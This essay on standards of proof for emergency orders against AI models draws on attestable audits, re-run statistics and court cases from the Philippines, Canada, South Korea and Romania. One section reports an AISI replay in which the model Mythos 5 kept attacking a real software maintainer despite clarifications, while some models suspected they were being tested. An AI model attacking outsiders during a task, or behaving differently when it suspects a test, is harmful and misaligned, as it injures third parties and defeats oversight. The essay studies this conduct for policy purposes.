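Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way to prove which model produced a test result, even when the developer and the auditor distrust each other. The test runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs there. The developer loads an encrypted model, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions and code. After the test, the hardware signs a certificate that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The certificate goes into a public log.

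Users can later ask for proof that the model answering them is the one that received the score. If Northlake ran its public service this way, a signed record could show which version was running at 2 a.m.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Processing 100,000 tokens, or fragments of text, cost $5.80, compared with 12 cents on an ordinary graphics processor, and took about 110 times as long. They also had to compress the model to make it fit, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. A developer could reasonably object that the auditor had tested something slightly different from its product. The researchers expect newer processors to reduce the overhead to about five times, but when they wrote, the secure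 mode on those processors could not spread one model across several of them.

Everyone involved also has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware. The prototype used Amazon's hardware. Amazon was also the source of the disputed jailbreak report in June 2026, so Anthropic might not have accepted an Amazon certificate in that case. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several companies' hardware and letting each party choose which certificate to trust, but then a flaw in any one of the systems could leak the weights.

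A certificate also can't show that the test was sound. If the instructions still contained the plant administrator's password, the hardware would still sign the result.

### How many runs an independent re-run needs

Outsiders can often check a test claim by repeating the test, and simple arithmetic shows how much a repeat can prove. In an invented example, the ministry's testers report that Northlake's model broke into a simulated water plant in 12 of 20 runs. A university team then repeats the test and gets no break-ins in 20 runs.

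If the true rate is 60%, each run has a 40% chance of passing without a break-in, and the chance that all 20 do is 0.4^20, or about 1 in 90 million. The 60% is only an estimate from 12 out of 20 runs, and the true rate may be lower. But even at 36%, roughly the bottom of the usual 95% margin of error, the chance would be about 1 in 7,500. So the two teams almost certainly did not test the same thing in the same way.

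This could happen without anybody lying. The university may have tested a newer version, left the safeguards on or given the model less time, and the ministry may have left the password in its instructions. The university should next run the ministry's exact files on the escrowed model, with somebody from each side watching. If the break-ins still don't appear, and the ministry cannot produce the original transcripts, fabrication becomes much more likely.

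Rare behaviour is harder to reproduce. Suppose the ministry saw one break-in in 200 runs and the true rate is also 1 in 200. A team that does only 20 runs will see no break-ins about 90% of the time, because 0.995^20 is about 0.90. The team needs about 598 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

| True rate of the behaviour | Chance that 20 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
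|---|---|---|
| 60% | About 1 in 90 million | 4 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 598 |

These figures assume that runs do not affect one another and that conditions stay the same. Runs can also be long, and those in the incidents Anthropic investigated each took 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 10 hours each, 598 runs would take more than eight months one after another, or less than a day if the testers had enough computing power to do them all at once. A statute should therefore require the ministry to state the rate it claims, so that the court can tell how many runs a re-test needs, and should give the testers the computing power they need. Otherwise Northlake could answer a truthful report of a rare danger by publicizing just 20 clean runs.

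### AISI's replay of its own incident

The logs from AISI's July incident did not show why Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer. The model had kept calling its targets "personas", as though the designers of the exercise had invented them. If it attacked only because it had mistaken a real person for a fictional one, telling it that the person was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and AISI (2026) published the results on 23 October.

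When a long task fills the space a model has for text, the software has it summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A second AI model simulated the replies from GitHub and other services, and nothing was connected to the internet. The researchers ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they asked the model at the same point whether an attack would harm a real person.

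With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. But with all 16, it continued the attack in every trial (the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it). When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 trials. A simple misunderstanding therefore cannot explain its behavior. The researchers also identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models used to conclude that the maintainer was fake. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but many human programmers keep such files.

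Eight models were then tested in 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5 in 1%, while two models never did.

Investigators of an alleged emergency could copy much of this design. The researchers started from a preserved file, changed the facts shown to the model, kept the rest of the situation the same, and repeated each version many times. They also gave unredacted transcripts to a few researchers at Anthropic and arranged to share them with METR for independent review.

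The replay was not an independent re-run, however, because AISI was investigating its own incident. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so it had some interest in emphasising the model's faults. The researchers also used Claude Opus 5 both to simulate the outside world and to classify the results, so an Anthropic model was grading other Anthropic models. The sample of 25 trials was also small: even if Mythos 5 would refuse one time in ten, it would have about a 7% chance of attacking in all 25.

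A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In the 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident for that reason. Newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 but suspected more often that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much safer they were. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, which makes its results harder to dismiss.

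Anthropic had already run a similar experiment on a different Mythos 5 incident, in which the model uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Making it clearer that the internet was real did little to change the model's behaviour, although the model stopped once the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had a commercial reason to judge its own model more kindly, so its broad agreement with AISI is good evidence.

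AISI published its replay almost three months after the incident, far too late to inform a decision about an emergency order. But the central experiment consists of short trials from one saved point, so a team that already had the files and the software could probably repeat it in a day or two.

### When a second report adds nothing

Officials often feel more confident when two agencies report the same danger, but whether that confidence is justified depends on where the second report came from.

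Suppose only one in 20 of the warnings the ministry receives about water plants turns out to be right. Before anybody looks at the evidence, the odds that Northlake's model is dangerous are 1 to 19, a probability of 5%. A laboratory then reports that the model can break in. The laboratory's past record suggests that it issues such a report for 90% of models that can do this and 10% of models that can't, so the report is nine times as likely if the model is dangerous. Multiplying the odds by nine gives 9 to 19, which is a probability of 9/28, or 32%.

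If a second laboratory with the same record tests the model independently and agrees, the probability rises to 81%. But if the second laboratory only rewrote the first report, the probability stays at 32%, because the minister still has evidence from only one test.

Something like this may have happened in June, when White House officials and the Treasury Secretary reportedly both heard about the jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive. If so, their agreement would have added no evidence beyond his account.

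Investigators can look for copying by asking each source who saw the original data and by comparing mistakes, since two teams working separately are unlikely to misspell the same file name. Teams that didn't copy each other may still be only partly independent, for example if their test software contains the same forgotten password or they use the same AI model to grade their transcripts. The second report then still strengthens the evidence, but by less than a factor of nine.

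The possibility of forgery limits how strong any single report can be as evidence. If somebody would forge a convincing report for one in every 20 harmless models, even a perfect-looking report is at most 20 times more likely to appear when the danger is real than when it isn't. Here, such a report could raise the probability of danger only to just over 50%, however many screenshots it included. The standard of proof determines how high that probability must be before a minister may act.

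### What the US rules of evidence require

Federal trial courts ask whether a machine's output is authentic, meaning that it is what the party offering it says it is, and whether it is reliable, meaning that it is likely to be correct. A false entry in a carefully preserved log can be authentic but unreliable.

The Federal Rules of Evidence make authenticity easy to establish. Under Rule 901(a), a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is genuine. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify a computer record in writing. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system "produces an accurate result". The Texas Law Review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* explains that critics think this provision confuses authenticity with reliability.

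The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes for the federal courts, has spent three years considering whether AI calls for stricter rules. It has two drafts, and neither is in force:

- **Rule 707** deals with AI output that a party offers without an expert, but that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The party would have to prove that the method was reliable, ordinarily by calling an expert to explain it, and give the other side notice.
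- **Rule 901(c)** deals with deepfakes. A party who calls an item a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic.

The committee sees little urgency about deepfakes because courts have rarely encountered them. Only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026). The committee published an earlier version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and rewrote it after mixed responses. In May 2026 it put both drafts on hold, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the courts need either rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and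 Questions for Consideration*. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

Drafters of an emergency statute shouldn't wait for them. The deepfake draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it would not cover a transcript that a contractor altered by hand. And a judge who reviews only the ministry's file does not normally apply trial rules to the papers in it. A drafter could borrow the committee's two steps and widen them: "If the company produces evidence that an item is false or altered, by whatever means, the court may not rely on it unless the government proves that it is probably genuine." The first step stops the company from simply calling every inconvenient log a fake, but it works only if the company has been able to examine the item.

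The ideas behind Rule 707 would be useful for evidence that an AI model has graded. Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, so when an official testifies that a model attacked in 60% of runs, the figure may come from another model's classifications. The committee's draft note would have judges consider what records such a system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output and whether independent people have evaluated it. A statute could add an easy check by requiring the government to hand over the grading instructions and a random sample of the transcripts, including some that the software marked harmless. People from each side could then read the same hundred transcripts and tell the court how often the software was wrong.

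## Choosing the standard of proof

Even after an independent re-run, a minister usually has only a probability, not certainty. Legislators must decide how high that probability has to be before the minister may act, and which facts a court may consider when it reviews the decision. The second choice can matter more. The Philippines and Canada both rewrote their emergency laws after governments used the old ones harshly, and their courts have since reached opposite results.

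### The attack on Enrile's car

On the evening of 22 September 1972, gunfire hit the official car of the Philippine defence secretary, Juan Ponce Enrile, in Manila. Enrile was riding in a different car and was unhurt. The next day President Ferdinand Marcos announced martial law on television and cited the attack as one of his reasons. He jailed opponents, closed newspapers and stayed in power until 1986.

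In February 1986, as he turned against Marcos, Enrile admitted that the attack was fake, but in his 2012 memoir he insisted that it was real. Marcos's proclamation is dated 21 September, the day before the attack, which gives some reason for suspicion whichever version is true, although historians disagree about when he signed it.

Filipino judges had little power to investigate. In 1951 the Supreme Court treated the president's view of a rebellion as final. In 1971 it agreed to review the facts, but only to ask whether the president had acted arbitrarily, and in 1983 it returned to the 1951 position.

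### Article VII, section 18

After Marcos fell, a commission wrote the 1987 Philippine Constitution with his example in mind. Article VII, section 18 allows martial law only during an actual invasion or rebellion, and only when public safety requires it. The drafters removed "imminent danger" as a ground because they thought it too easy to abuse. Martial law lasts at most 60 days unless Congress extends it, and Congress can revoke it sooner.

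Section 18 also lets any citizen ask the Supreme Court to review "the sufficiency of the factual basis", and the court must rule within 30 days. The citizen need not have suffered any harm. An AI statute could usefully copy this rule, because a developer under pressure may prefer to settle, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and then nobody else may be able to make the government show its evidence.

### Lagman v Medialdea

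The main test came on 23 May 2017, when government forces tried to capture an Islamist leader in Marawi, a city on the southern island of Mindanao. His fighters and the allied Maute Group fought back and occupied much of the city. At about 10 p.m. President Rodrigo Duterte, who was in Russia, declared martial law across the whole of Mindanao. Three groups of citizens challenged the proclamation. On 4 July, 29 days after the first petition, the court upheld it in full by 11 votes to four.

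Justice Mariano del Castillo's majority opinion in *Lagman v. Medialdea* (2017) set the standard at probable cause, which he defined as evidence that a rebellion was "more likely than not" under way. American lawyers usually use the term for a weaker standard. Del Castillo thought a higher standard would restrict the president too much, but he also rejected the government's argument that the court should ask only whether President Duterte had acted arbitrarily.

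The court considered only facts that Duterte knew or could have known when he signed, as he had set them out in the proclamation and in his report to Congress. He could rely on military intelligence without verifying it.

The petitioners argued that several statements in the report were false. Duterte had written that the fighters attacked a hospital, but its chief told reporters that they had brought in an injured man for treatment. He also wrote that they ransacked a bank, which its employees denied, and that they burned down a college, which the petitioners said was still standing the next day. The majority dismissed the news reports as hearsay. They added that the petitioners had challenged only five statements, and that the rest of the report was enough. It described, for example, a raid on the city jail that freed at least 68 inmates and the capture of three bridges.

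A sensible method is to cross out the doubtful statements and ask whether the rest meet the trigger. Nobody could seriously doubt that there was fighting in Marawi, where 418 people had died by the day of the ruling. The same method would work for an AI model. If the water plant's firewall and an internet provider both recorded the attack by Northlake's model, a court could discard a forged transcript and still uphold the suspension.

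But Del Castillo went further and held it irrelevant if later events proved that officers had misinformed the president, because the court reviews the "sufficiency, not accuracy" of his information. Under that rule, an order can stand even if all the evidence for it was forged, provided the person who signed it did not know. If an aide had staged the attack on Enrile's car without telling Marcos, the attack would have counted in favour of martial law even after the aide confessed.

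The rule also makes the standard of proof weaker than it sounds. The majority asked whether the facts in the report, if true, made a rebellion more likely than not, without asking how likely those facts were to be true.

### The dissents and the defence

The four dissenters disagreed about where martial law was justified, according to Vera Files' *Dissenting voices*. Antonio Carpio would have allowed it only in Marawi, reasoning that the ability to rebel elsewhere is not rebellion. Maria Lourdes Sereno and Alfredo Benjamin Caguioa would have allowed it in a few provinces. Only Marvic Leonen rejected it completely. In a 2018 dissent, Leonen called the majority's deferential review a "reincarnation" of the doctrine that had kept courts from examining Marcos's reasons.

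Caguioa made the most useful argument for a drafter. When the court refused to reconsider in December 2017, Del Castillo repeated that accuracy was not the test, and Caguioa replied that a judge cannot call evidence sufficient without caring whether it is true. He noted that section 18 does not ask the court to blame anyone. A president who acted in good faith on a false report has done nothing wrong, but that is no reason to keep a region under martial law. Caguioa concluded that the court should consider the facts as they stand on the day it rules, so new evidence could justify a proclamation that started with too little support or end one that started with enough. He also argued that the court should expect better evidence from the president because of his superior intelligence service.

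Senator Leila de Lima, a former justice secretary then in police detention on drug charges, attacked the ruling in *A court's abdication*. She argued that the facts must first of all be true, and that if five statements were doubtful, the court should have questioned the others. She thought neutral news reports should have been enough to make the court investigate, without the petitioners having to prove the statements false. She added that the military is not neutral, so civilian judges should not simply accept its account.

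The majority argues that a court cannot reassess a battlefield judgement. Judges have no troops or intelligence officers, and a president who waits to verify every report may act too late. Del Castillo noted that nobody on the court could have predicted which towns the fighting would reach. The Supreme Court of the Philippines' *G.R. No. 243522* (2019) includes Leonen's claim that the Maute Group lacked the numbers and sophistication to hold ground in Marawi. The fighters held parts of the city for five months, which supports the majority's argument.

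This is a good defence of what Duterte did on the night of 23 May, but a weaker defence of ignoring what people had learned by 4 July. The majority relied on two other safeguards, the 60-day limit and Congress's power to check whether the facts behind the proclamation were accurate. Both houses had already endorsed the proclamation, and Congress later extended martial law until the end of 2019.

An AI emergency is also easier to reconstruct than a battle such as the first night in Marawi, because testers can often run the same model again from a saved point. A drafter could therefore make the minister's good faith, and any penalty, depend on what the minister knew when signing, and make the order's continuation depend on what the evidence shows when the court rules.

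### Canada's convoy rulings

Canada's *Emergencies Act* of 1988 replaced a wartime law under which the government's proclamation was "conclusive evidence" that an emergency existed. The first draft of the new law would have let ministers act if they were "of the opinion" that there was an emergency. The final text requires them to believe it "on reasonable grounds". Canadian courts generally take this standard to require more than suspicion but less than proof that something is more likely than not.

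The government first used the Act in 2022. In late January hundreds of trucks blocked the centre of Ottawa in a protest against COVID-19 rules, and other protesters blocked crossings into the United States. On 14 February Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency throughout Canada. It banned some gatherings and made banks freeze about 257 accounts. It revoked the declaration nine days later.

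Ministers needed reasonable grounds to believe that there was both a threat to the security of Canada and a national emergency. The Act takes its definition of such a threat from the law on the intelligence service, and the relevant part requires the threat or use of serious violence for a political, religious or ideological goal. A national emergency had to be one that a province could not handle and that no other Canadian law could deal with effectively.

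In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court found that the government had met neither condition. According to the summary in the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), he accepted that the blockades had done real economic harm, but did not regard lost trade as serious violence. The best evidence of violence came from Coutts, Alberta, but police there had used ordinary criminal law to seize 14 firearms and charge four people with conspiracy to murder. Most provincial premiers had told Trudeau they did not need the Act. Mosley called the claim of an emergency throughout Canada an "overstatement", because local police were coping nearly everywhere except Ottawa.

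He also wrote that the government's reasons would have been enough if the Act had left "threats to the security of Canada" undefined. So the government lost mainly because the Act defined that phrase precisely, and a higher standard of proof would have added little.

The Act requires an inquiry after every use. The inquiry concluded that the government had met the threshold, but Mosley admitted some of its papers as evidence. One was an email from the head of the national police, who thought her officers had not yet used all the tools they had. She had not been able to tell ministers this at their meeting on 13 February.

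The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the ruling in January 2026. The Supreme Court agreed on 22 October to hear the government's appeal but gave no reasons (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). It had not ruled by early December.

The government accuses the lower courts of judging with "20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). Mosley gave this complaint some support when he wrote that he had at first leaned towards the government, that he might have agreed with ministers if he had sat at their table, and that he had a fuller record than they did. A lawyer interviewed in National Magazine's *Federal Court of Appeal says use of Emergencies Act was overreach* also thinks that courts should judge the decision by what ministers knew. The appeal judges replied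 that the extra papers had either been before the cabinet or fell within recognised exceptions, such as the one for papers showing that ministers lacked evidence on a point. The premiers gave their view before Trudeau acted, so relying on it was not hindsight.

| Point of comparison | Philippines, 2017 | Canada, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | More likely than not | Reasonable grounds to believe |
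| Evidence the court considered | The proclamation, the president's report and a closed briefing | The government's reasons and record, plus selected inquiry papers |
| Reach of the emergency | For the president to decide | A claim the government had to justify |
| Time to the first ruling | Six weeks | Nearly two years |
| Result | Upheld | Unlawful |

Canada's government lost even though its standard appeared easier to meet. This was partly because Marawi was a battle and the Ottawa protesters mostly blocked traffic, so each court might have reached the same result under the other's law. But the Canadian judges also tested the government's claims against a narrow definition, and required the government to justify the reach of the emergency as well as its existence. A drafter should include both requirements in AI emergency powers. Evidence that one user misused a model might justify suspending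 that user, but suspending the model worldwide requires evidence of danger on that scale.

The Canadian cases are less informative about forgery because the parties largely agreed on what had happened. Canada's ruling also came long after the emergency had ended. Because the Philippine court had a deadline, it ruled while martial law was still in force.

### Matching the proof to the cost of a mistake

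A single standard of proof for every emergency order would be too strict for a one-day pause or too lax for deleting a model. A simple formula from decision theory shows how the standard should change with the order.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. B is the net benefit of the order if the danger is real, meaning the harm it prevents minus what it costs. C is the cost of the order if the danger is not real. On average the order does more good than harm when

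p × B > (1 − p) × C

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p × (B + C) > C. The minister should therefore act when

p > C / (B + C)

The values below are invented, and only their ratio matters.

| Order | B | C | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | 20 | 1 | 1/21, or about 5% |
| Three-month suspension | 20 | 5 | 5/25, or 20% |
| Permanent recall | 20 | 30 | 30/50, or 60% |
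| Takeover of the laboratory | 20 | 80 | 80/100, or 80% |

In the earlier example about Northlake, one laboratory's report put the probability of danger at 32%, and a second, independent report raised it to 81%. One report would therefore justify a three-month suspension, but a permanent recall would need both.

One in 20 of the ministry's warnings was right, so a warning alone just passes the 5% threshold for a pause. If the ministry paused a model after each of 20 warnings, it would gain 20 once and lose 1 nineteen times, a net gain of 1. If only one warning in 25 were right, pausing after all 25 would gain 20 and lose 24. Such a small margin is a poor reason to switch off models on rumours, so a statute should require some direct evidence about the particular model, even for a pause.

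The formula compares an order only with doing nothing. In the table, a pause has the same benefit as a permanent recall at a thirtieth of the cost, so a minister who can choose either should always choose the pause. The 60% threshold matters only when a pause would no longer work, for example because the developer has secretly restored the model twice. An order must therefore still meet the condition that no lesser measure would prevent the harm, however strong the evidence is.

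Officials could also abuse the formula by inflating B. If a minister claims that a model could cause a catastrophe and sets B at 2,000, the threshold for a permanent recall falls from 60% to about 1.5%, which almost any model would meet. A small chance of an enormous disaster can justify an expensive precaution, but B is usually the least certain number, and the minister who wants the order should not set its value. The legislature should do this arithmetic in advance and write a fixed standard for each kind of order into the law.

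The standard would have to be put in words, because no judge can tell a 5% probability from an 8% one. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" would suit a short pause, and "reasonable grounds to believe" would suit a suspension of some months. "More likely than not" is slightly too low for a permanent recall on these values. The higher American standard of "clear and convincing evidence", which lawyers there often put at around 75%, would suit both recalls and takeovers. An order without an end date, like Lutnick's in June, should have to meet the standard for a permanent one, because nobody can say how much harm it will do.

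The law should also specify that the standard applies to the factual conditions taken together. Suppose a court thinks it 60% likely that the break-in happened, 60% likely that Northlake's model was responsible if it did, and 60% likely that a repeat would cause serious harm if both are true. Each condition is more likely than not, but the chance that all three are true is only about 22%.

### Why a higher standard does not stop a forger

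A higher standard of proof protects well against honest mistakes, which tend to rest on weak or incomplete evidence, but much less against forgery, because a forger can read the statute and fabricate whatever evidence it requires.

Suppose a ministry receives 50 requests for emergency orders. Forty contain honest evidence of varying quality, and ten contain forgeries. Under a low standard all 50 succeed, so one order in five depends on a forgery. The legislature then raises the standard. Thirty of the honest requests now fail, because real test results are often messy and real logs have gaps. The forgers add a second screenshot and find a more confident expert, and all ten succeed again. The same ten forgeries now account for half of the 20 orders granted.

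A judge who allowed for forgery would be harder to fool. At the forgery rate assumed in the earlier example, even a perfect report leaves the probability of danger just over 50%, too low for a permanent recall. But this works only if the judge has a realistic idea of how common forgery is, and a deferential judge will tend to assume it never happens.

Raising the standard also helps a developer that wants to hide a real danger. Northlake could delete a few logs or publish a misleading test to bring the probability of danger down from 65% to 55%, and it would not have to prove that its model was safe.

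For more severe orders, it is therefore better to require a different kind of evidence, such as an outside company's records or an independent re-run, than more of the same kind. A statute could bar any permanent recall or takeover based on a single source, or on several sources that all relied on the same original. One source would be enough for a short pause, since an attack may leave no time to find another.

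## Letting the court establish the facts for itself

A law requiring an outside company's records or an independent re-run achieves little if the judges see only what the minister sends them. In 2017 the Philippine judges worked mostly from the president's own report. Seven years later, courts in South Korea and Romania each had to rule on an alleged crisis involving disputed claims about elections. The South Korean judges heard 16 witnesses before they removed a president, while the Romanian judges annulled a presidential election two days after the release of the intelligence notes they relied on.

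### Martial law in South Korea

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission, which runs the country's elections. Lawmakers, some of whom climbed fences to get into the Assembly, voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

He accused the opposition, which controlled the Assembly, of paralysing the government by impeaching officials, forcing through bills and cutting the budget. He also suspected election fraud. In 2023 the National Intelligence Service (NIS) had inspected the commission's computers and found weak passwords and other flaws.

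The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, which left the Constitutional Court to decide whether to remove him. Within days the judges ordered him to hand over the martial law decree and the minutes of two Cabinet meetings. In January they admitted security-camera footage of the troops, according to The Korea Times' *Court selects ex-defense chief, military commanders as witnesses* (2025). They also granted Yoon's request for internal information from the election commission, which gave him a chance to support his fraud claim.

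The judges changed their procedure as the trial went on. *Yoon Suk Yeol’s impeachment trial* (Kim Da-sol, 2025) describes Yoon personally questioning his former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, about a conversation they had while drafting the decree. The minister replied, "Now that you mention it, I remember." When military commanders testified, the court stopped Yoon from questioning them himself and let him make a statement after his lawyers had finished. A court reviewing an AI order would need the same control over a minister who wanted to question the ministry's own testers.

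One important document was a handwritten list of politicians to be arrested. Hong Jang-won, a former deputy director of the NIS, testified that he had written it on the night of martial law. After the head of the NIS cast doubt on the list and Yoon's lawyers attacked Hong's testimony, the court called Hong back, and he brought the paper with him. Judges who review only a file cannot recall a witness whose evidence is disputed.

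The court also had investigators' written records of interviews, and Yoon complained that these differed from the witnesses' testimony in court. All eight judges voted to remove him, but they disagreed about such records. According to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보, two judges thought an impeachment court could relax the criminal rules on second-hand statements, while two others wanted stricter rules in future cases.

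### A sincere suspicion is not a crisis

The fraud claim came up at the seventh hearing, on 11 February 2025. Baek Jong-wook, a former NIS official whom Yoon's side had called, testified that outsiders could have broken into the commission's network. But the NIS had inspected only about 5% of the equipment and found no trace of an intrusion there, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Fraudulent Election' Dispute in 7th Impeachment Trial... No Testimony Supporting Allegations Found*. Baek declined to comment on whether there had been fraud.

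His answer was weak evidence either way. If intruders had tampered with ten machines, a random 5% inspection would have missed all ten about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). The inspectors would have had a 95% chance of finding a tampered machine only if there were at least 59. So the inspection could not rule out tampering, but Yoon had no evidence that any had happened.

The judges refused his request to check the number of votes against the voter list in one district of Incheon. Other courts had already examined many such claims. Of 122 lawsuits over the 2020 election, 117 had been withdrawn, dismissed or rejected. One of these apparently concerned the same district, and the Supreme Court of Korea (2022) dismissed it after an expert examination.

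South Korean law allows martial law only in an actual emergency comparable to war. The Constitutional Court compared each of Yoon's reasons with that condition, so it did not need to settle whether anyone had hacked an election. The findings below come from cafebluecafe's *Full English Translation of the Constitutional Court’s Ruling on the Impeachment*, an unofficial translation of the verdict the court read out on 4 April 2025.

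| Yoon's reason | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The Assembly had introduced 22 impeachment motions | This raised concerns about political misuse, but only two impeachment trials were under way |
| The opposition had forced through harmful bills | None was in force, because Yoon had vetoed them or had not promulgated them |
| The opposition had cut the 2025 budget | The cuts had passed only in committee, and the government was still spending under the 2024 budget |
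| Elections might be fraudulent | A suspicion is not an emergency, and the commission had announced that it had fixed most of the flaws before the 2024 election |
| Martial law was only a warning to the public | The law does not allow martial law as a warning, and Yoon had also sent troops |

The judges accepted that Yoon may have felt a heavy responsibility and said that his view of the opposition might deserve political respect. Neither point helped him, because the court found no "objectively justifiable emergency situation". Eungi Hong, a South Korean judge who translated the full decision, explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that a president's subjective sense of crisis is not enough.

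Under this approach, a court can end an order without finding that anyone lied. The judges also asked whether ordinary remedies were available, and told Yoon he should have used vetoes and the courts. Similarly, a minister who suspects that Northlake is hiding break-ins has good reason to inspect its logs, but not yet to suspend its model.

### The drones over Pyongyang

An objective test does not protect against an official who creates a real crisis. In October 2024, two months before Yoon declared martial law, North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang. In November 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged Yoon with ordering the flights to provoke an attack that would justify martial law. They cited notes about creating an unstable situation, taken from the phone of Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence.

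*Private Use of Military Power, Betrayal of the People* (Jang, 2026) reports that Yoon defended the drone flights as a legitimate response to the balloons full of rubbish that North Korea had been sending south. The trial court rejected this argument and sentenced him to 30 years in prison in June 2026. On 4 December the Seoul High Court cut the sentence to 23 years (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). The appeal judges interpreted the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly, as requiring actual damage to the country's military interests. They still found that the operation had caused such damage and that Yoon had approved it to create the conditions for martial law (AsiaOne, *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case*, 2026). In a separate case in February, a court had sentenced him to life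 in prison for leading an insurrection.

North Korea did not attack. If it had, South Korea might have had a real armed conflict, and Yoon could have pointed to the kind of emergency the law requires. A ministry could create a real emergency by secretly using Northlake's model to attack a water plant. The firewall logs would be real, and an independent re-run would confirm that the model could carry out the attack. Only evidence of what officials did beforehand would expose the plan.

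The Constitutional Court removed Yoon on five grounds, none of which concerned the drones. Criminal investigators with search powers needed many more months to build that case. A court that must decide whether officials provoked an event therefore needs access to their orders and messages from before it happened. To prevent endless searches through government phones, a law could require the company to produce some evidence of staging first.

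### Romania's annulled election

The nationalist Călin Georgescu, almost unknown a few weeks earlier, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the security services about the campaign. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court unanimously annulled the whole election.

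The court had announced on 5 December that it would consider the matter only after the run-off. Cantone (2024) cites experts who say that the judges skipped procedures and bypassed transparency because of the urgency. The judges acted on their own initiative, so nobody was assigned to argue the other side. They called no witnesses and gave Georgescu no hearing. UNITED24 Media, citing Romanian television, describes an informal five-hour session in which the judges reviewed the declassified papers.

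The security services had alleged cyberattacks on election bodies and a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. According to OSW (2024), they also said a businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, had spent about €1 million promoting him there. They inferred from the scale and coordination that a "state actor" was involved, and indirectly pointed to Russia. The court could have questioned the analysts who drew that inference, and asked TikTok for account data and the advertising agencies for their invoices.

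Two weeks later the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the money behind one of the suspicious TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which Iohannis had once led. The party said it had hired an agency for a campaign that did not name a candidate, and denied paying to promote Georgescu. The payment did not explain the cyberattacks or Peșchir's money, and Russia may well have interfered in other ways. But a Romanian party had paid for part of what had looked like a foreign operation, and the court could have learned this from an invoice before it ruled.

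In January 2025, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, published an urgent report on when courts may annul elections. The report, which did not decide whether the annulment was right, advised that a court should not annul an election solely on the basis of classified intelligence. Such intelligence can serve only as context because the public cannot verify it. The court should identify the violations and the evidence precisely, and the parties should be able to give their views. Declassifying the notes, as Iohannis did, only partly addresses the problem of verification, because people could read the conclusions but could not check the data behind them.

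The ruling also has defenders. PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, from a Polish foreign-policy institute, treats the affair as proof that Russia can and will interfere in Western elections. The judges had very little time. If they had waited and Georgescu had won, they would have faced the much harder task of removing an elected president. The court also relied on Georgescu's declaration that he had spent nothing on his campaign, which was hard to reconcile with so much paid promotion, no matter who had paid for it. This was a stronger ground than the alleged Russian role because anyone could compare his declaration with the advertising.

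Time pressure is a better argument for postponing the run-off than for annulling the first round. If Romanian law allowed a postponement, two or three weeks would have given the court enough time to question the analysts and see some invoices. A court reviewing an AI order can usually get that time by leaving a short pause in place while it investigates.

| Point of comparison | South Korea | Romania |
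|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Witnesses, footage, Cabinet minutes and investigators' records | Declassified intelligence notes |
| Who could challenge it | Yoon's lawyers, at 11 hearings | Nobody, before the ruling |
| Time to the ruling | 111 days after impeachment | Two days after declassification |
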